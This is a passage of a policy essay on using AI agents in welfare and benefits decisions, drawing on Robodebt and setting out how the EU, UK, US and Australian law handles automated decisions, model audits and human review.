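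Caputo mostly discusses regulation, but the argument applies well to benefits. An assistant that shows Pickett which payslip caused her debt would make an appeal easier, whether she or the agency runs the assistant. But an unlawful decision can still have a clear explanation. Anyone could have understood Robodebt's arithmetic if the department had put it in the letter. Including it would have helped people object, but those who never opened the letter would still have owed the money.

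Caputo also proposes changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. A big enough change to a model would require a new legal process, as would a change to the rule it applies. Courts would give more weight to a decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards.

The rule on model changes addresses a problem HMRC has had without AI, when it used pilot results to support a process it had changed since the pilot. A supplier can update a language model while the agency's procedures stay the same. Suppose the agency reruns 5,000 settled cases and the new version changes 50 results. If the agency makes a million decisions a year, about 10,000 people could get a different answer. Officials should read those 50 cases before they switch.

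Caputo notes that one evaluation can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not grow as fast as the caseload. But courts could trust these audits too much. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt did not test whether income averaging was lawful, so a court that deferred to an audit like that would have upheld the scheme. Judges should first decide what the law requires, then use the audit as evidence of whether the system follows it.

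Cheap agents weaken the case for dropping individual notices and hearings, even when the agents are well tested. Someone might draw the opposite conclusion from Ho and colleagues' argument for treating evaluation as due process. A check that costs £10 of a clerk's time is worth making only if it prevents at least £10 of expected harm. If an agent can make the same check for 20p, it is worth making even if it prevents a £100 loss only once in 500 cases. Agencies gave up individual checks largely because they were expensive, so they should bring many of them back as the price falls.

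Schmitz and Bryson insist on clear human lines of accountability and want staff to be able to verify that an AI system is working correctly, though they don't go quite as far as those who want a human to make every decision. A named official who must answer for a debt has a reason to look at it. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between people and machines an "ethics sink", and argue that ethics sinks result from design choices that agencies can avoid.

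The drawback is the workload. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 cases a week, spending 20 minutes on each would take about 180 full-time officials. If an agency had fewer, they would soon be approving cases unread. A better rule would require a person only for decisions that take something away from the claimant. If four in five discrepancies close without a debt, that would leave 4,000 cases a week, enough work for about 36 officials. The agent could close files, restore payments and approve straightforward claims by itself, while staff checked a random sample for overpayments.

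### What the law requires

European Union law comes closest to requiring human decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have serious effects, although national law can authorise them with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A benefits agency may therefore be unable to avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the AI agent recommends.

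The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Agencies will need people who can understand and override these systems, and claimants will have a right to an explanation of the AI's role. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees would probably fall outside it. This omission is serious because such rules caused most of the failures described here. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even readable rules can affect people in unexpected ways. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment could disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

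Britain has moved towards allowing more automation. A 1998 act already let a computer make social security decisions if an official was responsible for it. In February 2026, changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restrictions on automated decisions. An agency must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision counts as automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, which should discourage rubber-stamping. But these rights apply after the decision, so they don't guarantee that the agency will ask a parent for her side before it stops her money.

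In the United States, the constitutional right to due process and the Privacy Act's rules on verifying data matches apply whether a clerk or an AI agent does the work. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to test and monitor high-impact systems, assess their effects, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements in particular cases. Caputo reports that federal agencies had listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance. Federal law separately requires staff hired under a merit system to certify SNAP households, which limits how far a state can hand the decision to a contractor or an AI agent.

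Australia allows computers to make social security decisions but has no general law on how they should do it. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what personal information they use. This will help journalists and researchers find such systems, but it will not give a claimant the reasons for her debt.

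The Robodebt Royal Commission had proposed going further. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation (Recommendation 17.1). Under it, people would have a clear way to get a decision reviewed, departments would explain on their websites in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended that the government consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2).

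The government accepted both recommendations in 2023, in full or in principle, and consulted on a legal framework in late 2024. It had not delivered the general law by December 2026, and the Ombudsman's October report on aged care found that the health department had not complied with either. Because the recommendations are only to "consider" reforms, ministers can accept them without promising a law or an auditor by any particular date.

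Both recommendations also need updating for agents. Publishing Robodebt's business rules would have let any tax lawyer find the averaging, but experts cannot learn how a language model will treat Pickett by reading its code. A department that uses an agent should also publish the agent's instructions, permissions, test cases and error rates, withholding only details that would help people commit fraud. Recommendation 17.2 would have the auditor examine technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but does not mention lawfulness. The auditor should also have the power to check whether decisions are lawful, since that check could have stopped Robodebt.
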